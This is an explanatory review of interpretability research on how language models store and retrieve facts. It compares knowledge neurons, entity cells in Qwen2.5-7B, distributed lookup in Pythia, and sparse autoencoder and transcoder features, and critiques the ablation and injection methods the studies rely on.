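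One defence is that the variation comes from measurement error. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) argues that a single prompt can give inaccurate results because models perform very differently on different wordings, and recommends locating each fact with several queries in several languages. Chen and colleagues tried to allow for such errors by counting any neuron that appeared twice, rather than only those that appeared for every wording. Measurement error is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect, though all three of their methods build on integrated gradients and could share its faults.

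Chen and colleagues' remedy also keeps part of the original idea, by selecting neurons whose scores were high on average and varied little between wordings. Erasing these neurons in LLaMA3-8B scored 0.30 on other wordings of inconsistent facts and raised perplexity by only 9%. Many inconsistent facts therefore still seem to have some neurons that matter across wordings. Chen and colleagues defend the neuron as the most natural unit to study and the easiest to test, although other work, including *The Knowledge Microscope*, prefers features.

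### Weak edits and degenerate neurons

Changing these neurons alters the probabilities of answers more often than it changes the model's answer. Even in Dai and colleagues' experiment, only about a third of edits made the new answer the model's top prediction. Niu and colleagues' *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* cites a later evaluation of the same editing method on T5-XL and GPT-J, in which the success rate ranged from 1.66% to 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues conclude that information may be concentrated in these neurons while the rest of the model still determines the final output.

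A model may hold the same fact in more than one group of neurons, so a weak effect from changing one group does not necessarily mean that the fact isn't stored there. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) introduced the term "degenerate knowledge neurons" for this overlap. "Degenerate" comes from biology, where it describes different structures that can do the same job.

*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gave a more exact definition of degeneracy. Separate groups of some of a fact's knowledge neurons are degenerate if any one group is enough to keep the right answer about as probable as it is with all the groups active, and if the probability falls sharply when every group is off. To find these groups, Chen and colleagues clustered strongly connected neurons and kept the clusters that could express the fact alone.

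In GPT-2, switching off some of a fact's groups of neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 9.3% on average, while switching off all of them lowered it by 55.6%. For facts with four groups, the figures were 12% and 92%. Ablating a single group would therefore not reveal its importance.

Degeneracy can explain some negative results without abandoning the thesis, but it also makes the thesis harder to refute, since a defender can attribute any failed ablation to an undiscovered backup. Researchers can address this by predicting the backup group and then switching it off too, as Chen and colleagues did. Degeneracy also weakens the claim that a fact has one location. Hochman and colleagues found a similar redundancy between layers.

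A more serious problem is that removing the neurons credited with a fact can make the right answer more likely. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. Setting the 20 top-scoring neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer for 17 of the prompts, and the average change over all 20 was an increase of 8 percentage points. Copying the neurons' activations between prompts about different countries did not transfer the capital in any of the five pairs tested.

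The rise is puzzling because, read literally, the formula implies that setting any one neuron with a positive score to zero lowers the right answer's probability. Either the 20 neurons interact when they are switched off together, or Balogh's calculation differed from the formula. The experiment also covers only one layer of a small model, and most evidence from GPT models places factual recall in earlier layers. Still, it shows that a list of high-scoring neurons is not enough evidence without an intervention on the whole group.

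### Influence without storage

Even if attribution found a stable group of neurons, and changing them reliably changed the answer, this would not show that they store the fact. As Balogh notes, a road sign has a large effect on where drivers go but does not contain the destination. Some of the neurons in the GPT-2 experiment similarly seem to influence the answer without storing the fact. Eight of them were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, whatever the fact, and they mostly pushed the model towards common words such as "the" and "in".

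Dai and colleagues' filter might not remove general neurons, because a neuron that responds to almost every prompt also responds to every wording of one fact. In BERT, facts from different relations shared almost no neurons, which is better evidence that the neurons found there are not general. Balogh leaves open whether those neurons store facts.

Niu and colleagues applied the same search to English grammar, using pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses", and again found very small groups of neurons in BERT. One neuron appeared in the results for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Another appeared for 93% of nouns paired with "this" and 75% of nouns paired with "that". These neurons were in the same upper layers as the ones for facts and were about as localised.

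Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words that weren't used to find it, such as "both" and "several". It also made "scattered" less likely. That word is more common before plural nouns, but English grammar also allows it before singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues therefore think the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. By analogy, they argue that the neurons for facts hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Interventions on the grammar neurons flipped at most 5.2% of BERT's choices.

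The grammar experiment shows that the method is not specific to facts. The neurons for facts could still contain facts, because a model might store grammatical and factual associations in the same way. To show that they don't, we would need evidence that these neurons, too, respond to words instead of to what the words mean.

The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Niu and colleagues, which used Meng and colleagues' rank-one edits to MLP weights. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still described Ottawa as Canada's capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

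The first failure is compatible with storage in neurons, because a key-value memory works in one direction. A neuron that detects "Canada" and writes "Ottawa" need not have a counterpart that detects "Ottawa" and writes "Canada". People would not normally say, though, that someone knew the fact in only one direction. The toothache case is harder to explain, because both prompts test the same association in the same direction. It suggests that the edit attached the new answer to particular words. However, an association added by an edit may be narrower than those the model learned in training.

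### More facts than neurons

Another objection, which requires no experiment, is that a model that stores more facts than it has neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each fact. Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. At one neuron per fact, storing ten facts about each of 50,000 people, places and works would take 500,000 neurons, more than a model of that size has.

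Dai and colleagues' dataset has 27,738 facts, fewer than BERT's 36,864 neurons. But each fact has about four neurons, so storing all the facts without overlap would take roughly 114,600 neurons, about three times as many as BERT has. Some facts must therefore share neurons, since BERT could otherwise store only about 8,900 facts.

The count rules out a separate neuron, or a separate group of neurons, for every fact. It does not rule out small groups that overlap, because BERT's neurons can form about 77 quadrillion different groups of four, enough for each fact to have a different one. A few very common facts could also have neurons to themselves.

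Overlapping groups can work because the writing vectors add up. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of "Paris" and "Dublin" equally, and another raises those of "Paris" and "Oslo". If both are active, two neurons raise the score of "Paris" and only one raises the score of each other city. The model can then recover the right answer even though neither neuron is specific to Paris. As with superposition in general, this becomes unreliable if too many groups are active at once.

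The number of parameters in a model is a better guide to how many facts it can hold than the number of neurons. Parameters are a smaller unit of capacity, and each neuron in BERT has 768 weights in its detecting vector and another 768 in its writing vector. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites several studies in which the number of facts that trained models store grows with model size as fast as theory allows.

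The version of the neuron account that fits the count, in which facts share neurons, predicts that switching off the first neuron in the example above should weaken "Dublin" as well as "Paris", but not "Oslo". To test this, researchers would have to identify the other facts that share a neuron and measure the effect on each. These studies usually measure average damage to unrelated prompts, which could easily miss the effect.

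## Neurons as the marker of an entity

A knowledge neuron is supposed to help store one fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. Yona and colleagues tested a different hypothesis, that a single MLP neuron in an early layer activates when the text mentions Ireland and writes a vector that lets later layers retrieve the facts the model stores about the country. They call such a neuron an entity cell. The facts may be spread over many other units.

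The two claims predict different effects from disabling a neuron. Disabling a knowledge neuron for Ireland's capital should leave the model's knowledge of Ireland's currency intact, while disabling Ireland's entity cell should make the model forget the capital, the currency and everything else about Ireland, but nothing about Norway. A model would also need far fewer entity cells than knowledge neurons. One cell for each of 50,000 entities would be only about a ninth of the neurons in Mistral-7B.

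### The grandmother cell

The idea comes from neuroscience, where a "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person or thing, such as your grandmother. The term dates from around 1969, and neuroscientists at first used it mostly in jokes or to contrast with theories in which many cells together represent each thing. As *The Value of Failure in Science* recounts, the idea revived when researchers recorded single cells in people and found "Jennifer Aniston cells", which responded to different pictures of the same celebrity and to the celebrity's written name.

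These cells are very selective. The review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that they responded to only 1–3% of pictures shown, on average. Researchers could use their activity to tell which person a picture showed, but generally not which picture of that person. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 cells responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to the written name of what their picture showed.

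Such selective responses do not show that each concept has its own cell. A cell that responds to one picture in a hundred may also respond to things the researchers didn't show, and other cells may respond to the same picture. The review therefore favours sparse coding, in which a small group of cells represents each concept, and treats the grandmother cell as the extreme case. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, whose team made many of the recordings, does not think they found grandmother cells in the original sense.

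The question is easier to test in a language model, because researchers can read every neuron and change any of them.

### Finding entity cells

Yona and colleagues chose 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions derived from the Wikidata database. The entities were 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 others, many of them films. For each one they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. The prompts for an entity differ in the attribute they mention, whereas Dai and colleagues had varied the wording of a single fact.

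Some neurons are far more active than others on any text, so the raw activation a has to be put on a common scale:

z = (a − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 generic prompts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each neuron then gets a stability score:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

The score now uses the mean and standard deviation over the prompts about one entity. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate entity cell.

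Suppose a neuron has z-values of 8 and 10 on two prompts. The mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 1, so the score is 81. A neuron with values of 2 and 16 has the same mean but scores only about 12. However, a weakly active neuron can score highest if its two values happen to be close. Values of 2.0 and 2.1, for example, give a score of 84. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and Qwen2.5-7B, the main model they studied, has about 530,000 MLP neurons, so some close matches will occur by chance. They acknowledge that using two prompts can make the result for an individual entity unstable.

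The overall pattern does not look like chance. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, but the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 198 of the 200 entities. The exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also common words. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model trained further to follow instructions, had the same top neuron for 190 of the entities.

The score compares an entity with generic text, not with other entities, so a neuron for politicians in general could rank first for Obama. This seems to have happened rarely, because the 200 entities have 197 different top neurons, and the seven US presidents on the list each have their own.

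### Negative ablation

To test whether the model relies on these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They measured how well the model recalled facts about the entity on a scale where 1 is normal recall, using prompts with unfamiliar names as the baseline for not knowing the entity. When the factor for the Obama neuron (number 10,941 in layer 2) was −3, recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump fell only to 0.996.

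Yona and colleagues then applied the same test to all 200 neurons. For 131 of them, which they call trustworthy, the model lost a substantial part of its recall about the entity without breaking down in general. The pass rate was lower for people (26 of 48) than for places (56 of 82), and none of the 16 neurons in layer 0 passed.

They describe this as evidence that the neurons are necessary, but multiplying a neuron's activation by a negative factor does more than remove the neuron. Suppose the Obama neuron has an activation of 4 and a writing vector v, so it normally adds 4v to the residual stream. Setting the activation to zero would remove that 4v. Multiplying it by −3 makes the neuron add −12v instead, a change of 16v, which is four times as large. The model may be able to recall the fact without the neuron but still fail after such a large change in the opposite direction. Recall at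 a factor of zero would be a better measure of necessity.

The Trump control also doesn't rule out that any equally large change in activation at "Obama" would do similar damage. If the Obama neuron is nearly inactive on a prompt about Trump, multiplying its activation by −3 changes almost nothing, so the control confirms only that the neuron is selective. A stricter control would multiply by −3 the activation of a different neuron that is just as active at Obama's name.

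### Injection at a placeholder

The injection experiment is more convincing, because it has to produce the right answer instead of destroying it. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" At the X, they set the hidden vector to the average vector for entities, then changed the activation of one neuron to

m + α(v − m)

where m is the neuron's average value over entities, v is its value for the entity in question, and α is the strength of the injection.

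They had two questions for each of the 131 entities whose neurons had passed the ablation test. With the real name in place, the model had the first token of a correct answer among its top five predictions for 109 of the 262 questions. They report the injection results for those 109 questions:

| What the placeholder received | Right answer in the top five |
|---|---|
| Average entity vector only | 1.8% |
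| Average vector and another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| Average vector and the right entity's neuron | 63.3% |

One neuron usually worked as well as several. Of 79 entities, 41 passed with a single neuron and 42 with up to five.

The two controls show that the model cannot answer from the average vector and the question alone, and that a strong injection into an arbitrary entity's neuron does not help. The right neuron does seem to indicate to the rest of the model which entity the question is about. But the average vector already marks X as some kind of entity, so the neuron only has to shift it towards a particular one. Yona and colleagues say that the test does not build an entity's representation from nothing.

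The strength of the intervention, α, is a bigger concern. They tried nine values between 1 and 200 and kept the best one for each entity. If a neuron averages 0 over entities and reaches 5 for Obama, then α = 200 sets it to 1,000, a value it would never normally reach. Success at that value may not reflect what the neuron does on an ordinary prompt. They acknowledge that choosing the best of nine results also inflates the success rate, and they describe using a fixed strength as an important next step.

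Two questions per entity are also too few to show that a neuron gives access to all the model's stored facts about that entity. Researchers would need to ask about many relations for each entity and check whether the facts all return together.

### Entities or words

A neuron that marks an entity rather than a string of letters should respond to other names for that entity. Yona and colleagues repeated the search with altered names. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron in layer 2. "FBI" and its full form shared a neuron, as did versions of "Paris" in several languages and scripts. The tests resemble those of human neurons with pictures and written names, and the results are hard to explain if the neuron only matches a particular token.

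In the full list, some entities share a top neuron. Japan and the Empire of Japan do, which might be reasonable, since one is a former state of the other. But the city of Madrid also shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. In all three pairs, the longer name ends with the shorter one, so these neurons may be responding to the last word. The Madrid neuron passed the ablation test for both the city and the club. The Troy neuron passed for Troy but failed for Helen, which suggests that the model identifies her by some other means.

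Neurons like these could respond to the meaning of a word, in any spelling or language, without distinguishing between the entities whose names contain it. This hardly matters for "Paris", but it matters a great deal for a person whose first name and surname are both common, because neither word alone identifies the person.

### Other models

Yona and colleagues ran the same tests on six other models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the results were nearly as strong, with 123 neurons passing the ablation test. Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, also had its top neurons in early layers. The Obama and Trump test gave noisy results in that model, so the researchers illustrated the effect with London and Paris.

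The table compares the original model with the four from other families. A neuron passes the injection test if it restores at least 30% of the answer's usual probability and clearly beats both controls.

| Model | Passed ablation, of 200 | Of those, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

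OLMo's neurons passed the injection test about as often as Qwen's, but far fewer of them reached that test. Reversing an OLMo neuron reduced recall about the control entity too. In these four models, the top neurons were generally deeper and spread over more layers. Altered names led to exactly the same neuron only 30–50% of the time.

Yona and colleagues suggest that training data could explain why Qwen stands out. Another possible explanation is that early attention plays an unusually large role in Qwen models, as *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* reports. If attention has already gathered the whole name at its last token by layer 1 or 2, a single MLP neuron there could recognize it. This explanation is speculative, and the same study found that early MLPs matter in Qwen too. In either case, Qwen has the clearest entity cells but may not be a typical model.

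### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan et al., 2023), an earlier Google DeepMind project that looked for meaning in single neurons and mostly failed to find it. The project studied how Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. It used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football, and prompts of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The researchers chose athletes because many people share names like "Michael" or "Jordan", so the model has to combine the first name and surname before it can look up a fact about the person.

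In its second post, the Google DeepMind team found much the same steps as earlier studies of recall and matched them to layers. Attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the name, and MLP layers 2 to 6 turn it into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport with about 90% accuracy. Extracting the sport from that vector depends mainly on one attention head in layer 16. The team built its probe from the weights of that head and the unembedding, so the probe reads the sport the same way the model does. The text before the name made little difference, which suggests that the model looks up the sport whenever the athlete's name appears.

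They could then study the lookup almost in isolation. For two-token names, they added one vector for the first name to one for the surname and passed the sum through five MLP layers. This small network still got 86% of the sports right.

The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect an athlete's full name in one step. A neuron that computes ReLU(michael + jordan − 1), where each term is 1 if that name is present and 0 otherwise, is active only when both names are present. Each neuron could detect several athletes, and several neurons could respond to the same athlete, together outputting all the facts the model stores about that person. This is close to a shared version of the entity cell, and it implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person.

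The Google DeepMind team's third post tests this with nine facts about Michael Jordan. They replaced each neuron in MLP layers 2 to 6 with its average over all the athletes, one neuron at a time, and measured the effect on each fact. If the same neurons mattered for every fact, the effects would be strongly correlated. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games, perhaps because both answers are years.

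Other tests also counted against recognition in one step. The lookup got worse when the team cut the connections between the MLP layers, so later layers build on what earlier ones compute. They also measured how far a neuron responds to the full name beyond what its parts explain:

f(Michael Jordan) − f(Michael Smith) − f(Keith Jordan) + f(Keith Smith)

In practice they averaged over many other names. The result is 0 for a neuron that simply adds up the parts and 1 for the ReLU neuron above. Neurons that send information directly to the layer 16 head computed only about 23% of this effect themselves, and most of it came from combinations that earlier layers had already made.

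The extra steps help because a neuron that adds separate scores for the first name and surname cannot pick out every set of full names. Suppose such a neuron activates when the total passes a threshold. If it activates for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the four scores together exceed twice the threshold. Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan have the same four scores between them, so at least one of those names must also activate it. The team's second hypothesis was that early layers first scramble each full name into a vector unlike those of similar names, which later layers can then match to a sport. They found this only partly true. The MLP layers moved the representation away from a sum of first name and surname much more than layers with shuffled weights did, but information about the sport also built up gradually from the start, with no clean switch from scrambling to lookup.

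Some single neurons did have a meaning. One in layer 5 was more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete 89% of the time, and replacing its activation with its average made the model perform worse on baseball players. But this neuron marks an attribute that hundreds of athletes share, and it was also active on "External" in "External Links" on Wikipedia.

Nanda and colleagues gave up looking for an interpretable mechanism after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work. They argue that memorised facts offer little structure to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help a model predict that George Brett plays baseball, so they see no reason for training to produce meaningful intermediate steps. One neuron per entity would be easy to interpret, but they consider it very inefficient. They recommend treating the early MLPs as a lookup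 table and studying the output vectors. They do not claim to have ruled out an interpretable mechanism, and they note that 1,500 facts are few for five layers with about 10,000 neurons each.

### Whether the findings conflict

The results for Michael Jordan are the hardest to reconcile with entity cells. If Pythia had a neuron in layers 2 to 6 that gave access to everything it knows about him, averaging that neuron out should have harmed recall of all nine facts, and the correlations would have been higher. Jordan is as well known as most people on Yona and colleagues' list, so a lack of fame cannot explain why there is no such neuron.

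However, one team replaced a neuron with its average, which is a much milder change than the other team's reversal of a neuron at three times its strength. If several neurons help to recognize Jordan, the others might make up for the loss of one, but not for a strong push in the wrong direction. Nanda and colleagues mention such compensation as a possible problem with their own test. In that case, the model would have a small group of neurons for each entity, as in sparse coding, and the strongest member could look like a grandmother cell when researchers amplify it.

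The studies also use different kinds of names. Much of Yona and colleagues' list consists of places such as Paris and Tokyo, whose names need little combining of tokens, whereas Nanda and colleagues chose athletes because their names do need it. The efficiency argument is also weaker for famous entities. A separate neuron for each of the 5,000 best-known names would take up less than 1% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, and the model would use those neurons often. The model is much less likely to have a separate neuron for a little-known baseball player.

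The findings also partly concern different steps. Yona and colleagues think that entity cells give access to facts held in distributed circuits, which fits the distributed lookup in Pythia. The remaining dispute is about the step before the lookup, in which the model works out whom the prompt is about. In Qwen2.5-7B, for many famous names, a single neuron seems able to supply much of that information. In Pythia, recognition seems to be spread over several layers, at least for athletes. The models may simply differ, since Yona and colleagues did not test Pythia and found much weaker effects outside the Qwen family. Averaging out the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B and measuring the effect on nine facts about Obama would show whether they differ.

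## Features found by sparse dictionary learning

If a model needs many neurons to recognize one athlete, a direction that combines neurons may be a better unit of study than any single neuron. Researchers seldom know in advance which directions to look for, so they train a second network to find them, a method called sparse dictionary learning. This network learns to write each activation as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

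### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation h from one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Each row of W_enc is the direction along which the SAE reads one feature, b_enc is a constant vector, and σ sets weak readings to zero. The SAEs that Google published for its Gemma 2 models use JumpReLU, which leaves a reading unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Top-k SAEs instead keep only the k largest readings. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

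ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of active features times a constant λ, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and usually a worse reconstruction. Some SAEs penalize the sum of the features' strengths instead of the number of active features.

The dictionary usually has several times as many features as the vectors have dimensions. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, trained SAEs with 16,384 features on vectors of 4,096 numbers. The training data has no labels, so after training, researchers work out what a feature responds to from the texts that activate it.

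A small SAE can be built from the three arrows that illustrated superposition, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). It uses them as both encoder and decoder directions, with ReLU as σ. The activation 2A = (2, 0) gives the readings 2, −1 and −1. ReLU keeps only the 2, and the decoder returns (2, 0) exactly. The activation 2A + 2B = (1, 1.73) gives the readings 1, 1 and −2. ReLU removes the −2, leaving the correct two features, A and B, active, but the decoder returns (0.5, 0.87), half the original activation.

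### Removing and amplifying a feature

To ablate a feature, researchers encode the activation, set that feature's strength to zero, decode, and replace the original activation with the result. In the example above, ablating A replaces (1, 1.73) with (−0.5, 0.87). Only part of this change comes from removing A, because decoding with every feature intact would already have changed the activation to (0.5, 0.87). A cleaner method subtracts only A's contribution from the original, which gives (0, 1.73) and preserves the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct.

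Researchers amplify a feature the same way, except that they raise its strength instead of setting it to zero, often in proportion to the highest value they have observed for it.

A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input rather than reconstruct the activation it reads. Researchers can therefore use its features in place of the block's neurons to describe what the block computes, not just what is present at one point in the model. *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

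### Features and neurons on the same facts

*The Knowledge Microscope* compares features with knowledge neurons in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on facts from ParaRel, the dataset that Dai and colleagues used. For each fact, the researchers ablated every feature that was at least 30% as active as the strongest one. They chose neurons with a version of integrated gradients and set those neurons' activations to zero. They measured the relative fall in the probability of the right answer, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.12 scores 0.85.

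They also scored how interpretable each unit was. GPT-4o-mini received the three facts that activated the unit most, out of a sample of 20, and used them to predict its activation on six others. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

| Units | Fall in answer probability | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | about 0.85 | about 0.6 |
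| Features of the MLP activations | about 0.77 | about 0.6 |
| MLP neurons | about 0.45 | about 0.15 |

Ablating features of the residual stream thus had about 1.9 times the effect of ablating neurons. The gap was wider for single units, since ablating the most active feature lowered the probability by about 60%, roughly three times as much as ablating one neuron.

Features also responded more selectively than neurons. The researchers varied the share of facts in a set of 2,591 that belonged to five relations. The average activation of the features associated with those relations rose steadily with the share, while the neurons for the same relations were active even when none of the facts belonged to them. This shows that features can separate groups of relations, but not that they separate individual facts.

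As the worked example illustrates, the fall in probability after ablating features includes any error introduced by reconstruction, because the probability before ablation comes from the original activation and the probability afterwards comes from a decoded one. Ablating neurons avoids this error because it requires no reconstruction. A run with decoded activations and every feature intact would have shown how much of the fall comes from reconstruction.

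Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions can greatly reduce its factual recall. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, passed activations through four SAEs without ablating anything. At layer 1, the model still gave 95% of its correct answers about which countries cities are in with the best SAE, and almost none with the worst. At layer 5, it kept 77–88%. The Gemma SAEs are different, and may reconstruct activations much better.

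The features and neurons also came from different parts of the model. Ablating a feature of the residual stream can remove the contributions of many blocks at once, while a neuron contributes to the output of only one. Comparing neurons with features of the MLP activations is fairer, and it lowers the ratio from about 1.9 to about 1.7, so the difference in location explains little of the gap.

Some of the ablated features may have been unrelated to the fact. Selecting features by activation alone can pick up very general ones, and the researchers did not check whether ablating other, equally active features would have lowered the probability as much.

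Another of their experiments does not use reconstruction. They taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, and then tried to erase them by setting MLP weights to zero. One method used features to choose which weights to remove, and the other used neurons. The feature method made the models fail on about 80% of the erased questions and 70% of their rewordings, compared with 65% and 25% for the neuron method. It also preserved about 70% of answers to unrelated questions, while the neuron method preserved 20%. This is better evidence for features than the ablation result, although the two methods did not necessarily remove the same number of weights.

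### Separate groups for countries and relations

A feature that lowers the probability of "Beijing" might represent China, capital cities, or the fact that connects them. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities in Gemma 2 2B. They recorded the five strongest features at every token and layer of a prompt, and linked features in neighbouring layers if their strengths correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They then dropped features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. The remaining features formed separate linked groups.

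The researchers chose one group by hand for each of ten countries and three relations (capital, currency and language), based on how ablating it changed the answer. On a prompt about China's capital, the model normally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After they ablated the China group, the top answers were other capitals (Madrid, Warsaw and Rome). After they ablated the capital group instead, "China" rose to second place, behind "the".

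They next replaced one group with another by ablating the first and amplifying the second. In a question about China's currency, the model answered "Abuja" when they swapped in Nigeria and the capital relation, and "English" when they swapped in Nigeria and the language relation. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the intended answer, including swaps in two tasks about words.

| What they swapped | Country facts | Translating words | Changing verbs |
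|---|---|---|---|
| Country or word | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The Nigeria group led to different answers for different relations, so it does not simply promote "Abuja". The groups seem to represent the two parts of the question, while the model's weights supply the association between them. In this respect a country group resembles an entity cell more than a knowledge neuron. The main difference from an entity cell is that a country group spreads over many features and layers. When Deng and colleagues used only the most influential feature for each country and relation, the three success rates for country facts fell to 83%, 83% and 75%.

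Eight of the ten country groups start in the first layer, while the relation groups appear only in roughly the second half of the network.

Reconstruction error cannot easily explain these results, because it would be very unlikely to turn "yuan" into "Abuja". In the selectivity control, the groups for one country and relation were ablated, and the model still answered questions about other countries and relations almost perfectly, even though it was running on decoded activations. Decoding alone does not seem to make Gemma 2 2B lose well-known facts, so the large falls in *The Knowledge Microscope* are probably not just reconstruction damage. Decoding could still have lowered probabilities without changing the top answer.

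The experiment covers only 30 country facts, and Deng and colleagues tuned how strongly to amplify each group. However, they tested the swaps with a different prompt template from the one they used to find the groups. In their preliminary experiments, ablating features that are active on a large share of tokens made the output incoherent, which is why a general feature can look important for any fact.

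The feature labels, which a language model wrote by summarizing the texts that activate each feature, were often misleading. None of the groups from prompts about Spain contained a feature labelled as being about Spain, so a researcher who searched the labels for "Spain" would have missed the relevant group. Some groups for a target language had labels about programming.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

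Some questions can be answered by combining two facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorized a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

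They replaced the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, and kept the attention weights the original model computed for this prompt. They added error terms to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the original blocks. They then traced how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. The graph has one path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to a group that promotes the names of capitals. The two paths meet at a group that promotes "Austin". A shorter path leads to "Austin" without going through "Texas".

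This graph describes the replacement, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model:

- When they pushed the "Dallas" features to negative values, the "Texas" features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. The features that promote capitals hardly changed.
- When they did the same to the features that promote capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.
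- When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The last result is the strongest, because a model that relied only on a memorized link from Dallas to Austin should not have changed its answer to Sacramento. It shows that an intermediate state can determine the answer, but not how much the model relies on this path without intervention. Some swaps with places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

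*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent how a model computes its output. In a toy model whose computation was known in advance, they replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step paths that produced the same output. The penalty for active features encouraged this, because a transcoder that writes to all later layers can skip the intermediate features. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

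For the Dallas prompt, this objection applies mainly to the direct path to "Austin". A transcoder with this bias would make two steps look like one, so that path could be partly an artefact. The bias would not create a false "Texas" step, and the swap to California is independent evidence for that step.

### The same steps in MLP neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Many compared features with the coordinates of an MLP block's output, which is part of the residual stream and has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations inside the block, one for each MLP neuron.

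They looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Let m be the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. They measured how faithful a circuit is with

(m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m_circuit comes from a run in which every unit outside the circuit has its average activation, and m_empty from a run in which all units do. If the full model's difference is 6, the empty circuit's is 0 and the circuit's is 5.4, the score is 0.9. They also reversed the test, averaging out the circuit itself, to see whether anything outside it could do the same job.

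The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With integrated gradients, they were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, an attribution method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers while computing gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect scores on both tests, and the gap with SAE features closed. Neurons were also competitive with features in the two Gemma 2 models.

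This may explain part of the result in *The Knowledge Microscope*, which used a version of integrated gradients to choose neurons. A better method might have found neurons with larger effects. However, the two studies measured different things, and verb agreement is a choice between two grammatical forms, not a stored fact.

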